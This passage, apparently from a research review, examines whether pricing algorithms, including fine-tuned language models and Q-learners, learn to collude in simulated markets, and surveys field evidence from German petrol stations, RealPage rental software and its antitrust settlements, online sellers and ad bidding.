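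The cheating rival charges the monopoly price but cuts it by 10 to 25 percent in about half of all periods. It stops cheating for ten periods if the model starts a price war by charging at least 0.1 less than both the Nash price and the rival's reduced price. The model never learned to start a price war and instead learned to copy the rival's last price. Copying is immediately profitable because the rival has often returned to the monopoly price by then, so the model undercuts it. When two copies of the model played each other, the same rule punished price cuts, so the model had learned to enforce high prices as a by-product of exploiting a cheater.

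The pairs trained against tit-for-tat and the pairs trained against the cheater charge the same price and earn almost the same profit, so an observer of the market couldn't tell them apart. Tran and Yu also put one model of each kind in the same market. When the model trained against tit-for-tat cut its price, the other matched the cut and made it unprofitable. When the model trained against the cheater cut its price, the other didn't respond, and the cut gained 0.40.

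Only four of the nine models trained against the cheater enforced high prices when paired with copies of themselves, two of them narrowly. Three other pairs kept prices high, but a 10 percent price cut was profitable. The remaining two pairs ended up with low prices. With so few runs, the true share that enforce high prices could be anywhere from 14 to 79 percent.

Copying a rival's last price only weakly deters price cuts, even when it works. Suppose one seller cuts its price from 2.00 to 1.80 and each seller then keeps copying the other's last price, so the two take turns being cheaper. The first seller gains 0.395 in each period when it is cheaper and loses 0.434 in each period when its rival is. The cut is unprofitable only if the seller values next period's profit at more than 91 percent of this period's. Smaller cuts are even harder to deter. In most of the pairs that Tran and Yu tested,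 cuts of up to 5 percent were profitable and cuts of 20 percent lost money.

A price war would have been a better response to the cheater. It costs 27 percent of one period's Nash profit, but an agent that always responded this way would earn 5 percent more over a 16-period episode than one that matched the cuts. The models tried it in only 5 to 23 of about 40,000 responses per run. Q-learners, which try every price, learned to start price wars in 49 of 50 runs, but needed 30 times as much experience.

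Tran and Yu then replaced one response in ten with a price war and trained the model as if it had chosen the war itself. The model learned to start price wars in all four runs, but in three of them it did so mostly in situations like those in training, such as after a cut from the monopoly price or early in a session.

Adding one line to the prompt could also change the prices. When Tran and Yu added "Reference price: 1.34", 12 of the 19 trained versions they tested charged exactly that price in at least 90 percent of periods.

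### Models that only receive instructions

Fish and colleagues looked for punishment by measuring how closely each agent's price followed its rival's previous price. Tran and Yu found that prices can follow a rival's without punishment. They repeated the experiment with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, and told it to consider only current profit. Its prices followed the rival's about twice as closely as GPT-4's had in the original experiment.

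GPT-5.2 matched a forced 10 percent price cut in full, although it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Tran and Yu rebuilt one of those two sessions and changed one sentence of the instructions to tell the model to consider only current profit. The model stopped punishing the cut, even though its notes still contained a rule to match price cuts. Its average response fell to 0.40, about the same as that of a firm that maximises current profit.

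The agents' writing does not reliably predict their behavior. Some models without additional training mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16 percent of their responses but never retaliated in the tests.

### Cartel-like trading without punishment

Tran and Yu also tested agents in Albert Kyle's 1985 model of a financial market. A few informed traders know what an asset is worth, while others place random orders. A market maker sees only the total of all orders and sets the price from it. Larger orders from the informed traders move the price against them, so they earn more jointly if they all trade less. Two traders who cooperate this way earn one eighth more than at the Nash equilibrium.

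Q-learning traders moved 86 percent of the way from the Nash order size to the cartel order size. But when Tran and Yu forced one trader to trade more aggressively for a period, the other did not react, and the first gained an amount equal to 23 percent of one period's Nash profit. Short-sighted Q-learners traded even less than a cartel would, although the threat of punishment gives them no reason to hold back.

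Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, explain this as over-pruning bias. If other people's random orders make a trader's large order unprofitable, the trader lowers its estimate of the profit from large orders and may stop placing them, so nothing corrects the estimate. If the large order is unusually profitable instead, the trader keeps placing such orders, and later results bring the estimate back down. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck. Profits vary more for large orders than for small ones, so traders abandon large orders more often.

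Two of Tran and Yu's experiments support this explanation. A Q-learner with no rival to collude with also traded too little. Two Q-learners traded at about the Nash level when they updated their estimates for every possible order, including those they had not placed.

Dou and colleagues find that Q-learners use punishment when there is little random trading and prices only loosely reflect the asset's value. Traders who rely on punishment collude more when there is less random trading or when they value future profit more, whereas traders who hold back because of over-pruning compete more when there is less random trading, and how much they value future profit hardly matters. Tran and Yu's results with little random trading were less clear, because the rival reacted to aggressive trading but too weakly to make it unprofitable.

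A trader with a better algorithm could exploit rivals that hold back by mistake. Dou and colleagues still expect firms to keep simple algorithms, because if one firm upgraded, its rivals would too, until hardly anyone made a profit. This would make the learning error last longer, but only if each firm gives up an immediate gain for fear that the people who choose its rivals' algorithms would punish it by upgrading them.

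In the same market, Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a copy of itself, learned to order exactly as many units as the value shown in its prompt, whether or not it had a rival. Two copies doing this earned 1.15 times the Nash profit, about as much as a cartel, when there was a lot of random trading, but only 0.30 times the Nash profit when there was half as much.

### Limits of the test

Tran and Yu trained models with at most 4 billion parameters for about 100,000 periods, split into 16-period episodes. Larger models or longer training might produce other strategies, and some larger models, such as GPT-5.2, can punish without further training. Both markets are highly simplified, with a fixed set of competitors. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's results are also limited to one type of algorithm in one version of the logit market.

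The result can also depend on how long the test runs. Suppose one seller cuts its price by 10 percent from 2.00, and the two sellers then keep copying each other. With a discount factor of 0.95, the seller that made the cut eventually loses 0.18. But over the nine periods that Tran and Yu measured, it gains 0.20, because it has the lower price in five periods and its rival does in four. A test that uses a one-period cut could also miss a strategy that punishes only repeated cuts.

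A regulator would need a copy of each firm's software and a realistic simulation of its market to run this test. It would be simpler to check whether a pricing program uses rivals' prices at all, but *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* warns that this may not be enough, because algorithms can learn to keep prices high by punishing themselves.

### Is a high price locked in?

The models trained against their own copies charge 1.50 and earn 1.05 times the Nash profit. They could earn about 1.5 times the Nash profit if both charged 2.00, though buyers would be worse off. They stay at 1.50 because it is close to the Nash price, so neither could gain much by changing its price alone.

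Sellers who charge 2.00 lose little by staying there, since moving together to the joint-monopoly price would raise their profits by only about 1 percent. Buyers care about how long the high price will last. An experiment with learning switched off can't show this, because an agent that no longer learns will not discover that a price cut is profitable.

Tran and Yu therefore trained one of the models that enforced high prices for 50 more rounds against its own copy. The copies still charged 2.00 and still matched price cuts at first, but their response now faded. A 10 percent cut became slightly profitable, while a cut of about 16 percent still lost money.

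## Evidence from deployed systems

In a real market, researchers usually cannot return the market to an earlier state, switch off a program's learning or force a seller to cut its price. They have to work from prices, often without knowing which firms use an algorithm. In October 2026, Lee called the field evidence on algorithmic pricing substantial and cited four studies, while Wu and Zeevi called it sparse and cited two of those four.

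### German petrol stations

The most detailed of these studies is about German petrol stations. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, found that pricing algorithms raised margins only at stations with local competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted an algorithm.

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report price changes to a public database within a minute. An earlier version of the study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021), uses these reports for 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018. To calculate margins, the researchers took each station's average weekday price for the most popular petrol and subtracted value-added tax and the wholesale price at the nearest refinery or storage site.

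No public list shows which stations use pricing algorithms, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. They measured how often a station changed its price in a day, how large the changes were and how quickly it reacted to a rival. For each measure, they found the week with the strongest statistical evidence of a break. If at least two of a station's three breaks fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. About 30 percent of stations qualified. Most of the breaks came in mid-2017, when trade publications reported that the software had become widely available in Germany.

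A station might adopt an algorithm because its business is already changing, which would distort a simple before-and-after comparison. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters may subsidise or support new software, but its decision to do so should not depend on conditions at a single station.

| Stations in the area | Who adopts | Change in average margin |
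|---|---|---|
| One | the only station | no significant change |
| Two | one of them | none |
| Two | both | up 3.2 cents per litre, or about 38% |

When both stations adopted, the pump price rose by 4 cents per litre. Margins started to rise only about a year after both had adopted.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023), by Clark and Ershov, two members of the team, summarises a later version of the study with a different test for adoption. The new test uses stations' responses to crude oil prices and local weather instead of the size of their price changes. Only about 20 percent of stations then count as adopters, and adoption raises margins by an average of 15 percent instead of 9. But in areas with two or three stations, all of which adopt, margins still rise by almost 40 percent, so the main result does not depend much on how the researchers identify adopters.

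### Did the petrol algorithms learn?

After both stations in an area adopted pricing algorithms, each became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting its own price. The method partly explains this change, because the researchers used fast reactions as one sign of adoption. But the stations did not become more likely to follow price increases, and the method does not explain why they responded differently to cuts and increases.

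Software that quickly matches a rival's price cuts can make those cuts unprofitable, even if it follows a fixed rule. Suppose two stations each sell 100 litres an hour for 12 hours a day, with a margin of 8 cents a litre. One cuts its price by 1 cent and takes 50 litres an hour of the other's sales. It earns €2.50 an hour more than before until the other matches the cut, and €1 an hour less than before afterwards. Over the day, the cut is profitable only if the rival takes more than about 3.4 hours to match it.

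Shell had already introduced a fixed price-matching rule in Germany in 2015. Its stations promised loyalty-card holders the lowest price among the ten nearest stations, updated within 30 minutes. Assad and colleagues cite two studies which found that average petrol prices rose very quickly afterwards. Their own results stay the same when they exclude Shell stations and their direct competitors.

The year's delay before prices rose is the best evidence that the algorithms learned, because a fixed rule would probably have raised prices soon after both stations installed it. Another possible explanation is that owners needed a year to adjust the software or to trust it, although one vendor reports that 80 to 90 percent of station owners leave its software's default operation unchanged. If the algorithms did learn, they probably did not start from scratch like Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners,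 which would have needed far longer than a year. Clark and Ershov explain that commercial programs first train on past prices, sales and costs.

Vendors disclose little about how their pricing software works. The Danish company a2i Systems has described a neural network that takes in a petrol station's prices and sales, its rivals' prices and traffic conditions. It is unclear from this description whether the program plans ahead or tries out unprofitable prices to learn from them. A program that only sets the price that is currently best given its rivals' past behaviour could not learn to collude. In any case, a2i told the researchers that it had never operated in Germany, although a trade magazine had reported that its software was available there.

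The stations may not have been independent learners either. Two neighbours with the same program might share data or react alike, and the researchers could not see which vendor each station used. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of petrol-pricing software to find out.

The study also measures the change in margins after adoption, not the distance from the Nash price. Calculating the Nash price would require sales data, which the researchers did not have. Margins may already have been too high before the algorithms arrived, since Germany created the price database partly because regulators feared tacit collusion. Station owners gained from the increase at drivers' expense, but without sales data nobody can say how much total welfare fell. If drivers bought almost as much petrol as before, most of the increase was a transfer from drivers to owners.

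### Online shops that reprice at different speeds

Prices can also rise because one seller changes its price more often than another. According to Lee, a 2023 study by Brown and MacKay showed that all sellers' prices rise when only some adopt faster pricing technology. Their evidence includes online sellers of medicines, and in their model prices can rise without collusion.

The two-seller market from Wu and Zeevi, where each seller earns 2.44 at the Nash price of 1.56, illustrates how this might happen. Suppose one seller can change its price only once a week, while the other uses a program that always charges the most profitable price given the slow seller's current one. If the slow seller raises its price by 1, the program raises its own by 0.2. If the slow seller takes this into account, its most profitable price is 1.63, and the program then charges 1.58.

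The slow seller earns 2.45, slightly more than before, and the fast one earns 2.48. Both gain at the expense of buyers. The fast seller's program follows a fixed rule, without learning or punishing price cuts, yet both sellers charge more than the Nash price of the one-period game. Field researchers who find supracompetitive prices therefore can't assume that the sellers' algorithms learn.

Lee also cites two studies of Amazon. Chen and colleagues found in 2016 that many sellers there used repricing algorithms, and in 2022 Musolff documented pricing patterns consistent with tacit collusion. Such patterns are weaker evidence than a forced price cut in a simulation, because fixed rules and learned strategies can produce the same sequence of prices. Researchers would also need sellers' costs to calculate a competitive price, and a marketplace doesn't display them.

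### Rental software with a shared vendor

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The software drew on confidential data from competing landlords, so its users were not independent in the way that two shops with separate vendors are. Landlords could still reject its recommendations.

The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) estimates that nearly one in four rentals in US apartment buildings uses a RealPage algorithm. It also notes that such software could make a competitive market more efficient by helping rents follow market conditions. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, found evidence of this in rent and occupancy data from 2005 to 2019. Landlords using the software charged lower rents in downturns and higher rents in recoveries. A rise in rents after adoption therefore does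 not by itself show that landlords coordinated.

Calder-Wang and Kim used a conduct test to separate the two explanations. In such a test, researchers first estimate how renters respond to rents. They then calculate what landlords would charge if each maximised its own profit and if a group maximised its joint profit, and check which fits the data better. Joint profit maximisation fitted better for landlords that used the same software. In slides from the same month, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) add that it did not fit better for landlords with different software. This is some of the best field evidence that sharing a vendor matters more than using an algorithm. In the slides, they also warn that the test is "not forensic evidence" of collusion or price fixing.

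Estimates of the cost to renters vary a lot. The White House figures below come from *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*, a summary by the housing advocacy group NLIHC. The number of units in the first row and the yearly costs in the other two are calculated from the published figures.

| Estimate | Extra rent per unit per month | Units | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
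| White House | $70 | about 4.5 million | $3.8 billion |
| Calder-Wang and Kim, slides | $53 | over 4.2 million | about $2.7 billion |
| Calder-Wang and Kim, paper | $25 | 4.2 million | about $1.3 billion |

The competitive rent in each case comes from a model, so the estimates depend on how well the model describes landlords who act alone. In their slides, Calder-Wang and Kim treat higher rents and more empty flats among the software's users as signs of coordination. But a landlord acting alone may also leave a flat empty while waiting for a tenant who will pay more. An article in PYMNTS, drawing on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, makes this point and adds that coordination is worth less when buildings are nearly full. A full building cannot take in tenants who leave a more expensive rival, so its owner already has little reason to undercut.

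Pooled data could also raise rents without coordination. If the data show strong demand, each landlord may raise its rent for its own benefit. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, are trying to separate this information effect from the effect of collusion. They use a Bayes correlated equilibrium, a set of recommendations that each landlord would choose to follow given what it knows. This concept is useful because researchers cannot observe exactly what each landlord knew.

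### What the RealPage settlements changed

The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in August 2024 and later added several large landlords to the case. RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025, and a federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing, and the court did not rule on whether the software had raised rents illegally.

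The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) limits both the software's data and its features:

- When it recommends a rent, the software may not use other owners' confidential data, except in limited cases where a building lacks enough data of its own.
- RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases.
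- These models may not pick up geographic differences finer than those between states.
- RealPage may not give competing owners in the same metropolitan area the same artificial demand curve.
- Any cap on how much a recommended rent can change must be the same for increases and decreases.
- RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting its recommendations.

The rule on artificial demand curves addresses a problem that a ban on sharing data would not solve. If the rents for two buildings are set from the same assumed demand, they might be similar even when no information is exchanged, just as identical UCB sellers in simulations try the same prices at the same time. The terms make landlords more independent but set no limit on rents. Landlords may still use the same program, including models that RealPage trained on old pooled data.

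Similar restrictions apply to some landlords. In March 2026, a judge approved the Justice Department's settlement with the landlord Greystar (Fowler, 2026, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*). In July, the department filed a proposed settlement with Willow Bridge, a property manager that has its own pricing software. The *Proposed Final Judgment* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026) would prohibit that software from combining confidential data from buildings with different owners, and would prohibit Willow Bridge from agreeing with other managers to use a particular pricing product.

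Renters brought their own lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 large owners and operators. A federal court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to an October 2026 filing described in Strupp's *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026). The settling companies deny wrongdoing. The settlements cover October 2018 to November 2025, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. Even at Calder-Wang and Kim's lower estimate of $25 a month per unit, $360 million equals only about three and a half months of extra rent for 4.2 million units.

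North Carolina's lawsuit was still active after the judge approved the federal settlement, WSOC-TV reported. RealPage has argued that this settlement leaves the states with nothing to sue over, and a group of states has asked the court to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. In the District of Columbia's separate lawsuit, a judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

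None of these cases settles how the law should treat independent learners. The RealPage lawsuits were about landlords sharing confidential information through a common vendor. Clark and Ershov note that in most countries a firm would not break competition law just by adopting a pricing algorithm on its own, even if it and its rivals ended up charging high prices.

### Bidding for advertisements

In online advertising, the agents' owners are buyers, so coordination harms the seller. Assad and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Decarolis and Rovigatti of intermediaries that use algorithms to bid for several advertisers. When competing advertisers shared an intermediary, they paid less and the platform selling the ad space earned less.

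Suppose three advertisers value an ad space at 10, 8 and 3, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If each bids its own value, the first wins and pays 8. If one intermediary represents the first two and withholds the lower of their bids, the first still wins but pays only 3. In both cases the space goes to the advertiser that values it most, so total welfare is the same, but the platform earns 5 less in the second.

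Decarolis and Rovigatti measured what advertisers paid, which shows who gained but not whether the ad spaces went to the advertisers that valued them most. They focused on the growing concentration of intermediaries, not on how the bidding programs learn. As with rental software, the competitors were not independent, because the same firm acted for several of them.

### Why field data cannot test the mixed-equilibrium theorem

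So and Ma's theorem concerns stable mixed equilibria, but varying prices alone don't show that a market is in one. In the two-seller version of Varian's model of sales, each seller draws its price at random from between 1/3 and 1, and charges more than 0.50 half the time. Sellers could produce the same overall frequencies by gradually undercutting each other from 1 to 1/3, then jumping back to 1 and starting again. The order of the prices could distinguish this cycle from a mixed equilibrium, in which a seller's next price does not depend on its rival's last one. But prices with no visible pattern could also come from changing costs or from a program that experiments. For example, Wu and Zeevi's sellers add random changes to their prices even though the equilibrium of their market is pure.

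To confirm that sellers are in a mixed equilibrium, researchers would have to show that every price a seller uses earns it the same expected profit. This requires data on each seller's costs and its sales at every combination of prices. The German data contain neither sales nor the stations' full costs. The stations also react to each other within the day instead of setting prices once and simultaneously.

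Stability is even harder to test. If prices returned to their usual pattern after a disturbance, this would show only that the pattern was stable under the algorithms the firms used, not that it was uniformly stable, as the efficiency theorem requires.

With more than two actions per player, uniform stability also depends on exact equalities between payoffs. Researchers estimate payoffs with some error, so they could show that an equality fails but never that it holds. Testing efficiency would also require estimating what each seller would earn from joint strategies the sellers may never have tried.

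### Language models in live markets

There is much less evidence on language models that set real prices. Keppo and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that such deployments were too recent to provide large-scale public data, which is one reason they ran simulations instead. They mention Project Vend, in which the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude set prices in a small real shop, and Delta Air Lines, which has announced that it uses generative AI to set some of its domestic fares.

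Neither example shows how competing language models behave. Project Vend tested one agent running one business. Delta competes with other airlines, but its announcement does not compare fares before and after the change, and the generative AI it mentions may not be a language model.

A field study of language models would also need more information than the German study had. Firms can change an agent's instructions or inputs overnight, and might do so without causing the sudden change in pricing speed that Assad and colleagues used to infer when firms had adopted pricing algorithms. Researchers would therefore need firms to provide their prompts, model versions and records of when people overrode a price, along with the prices.
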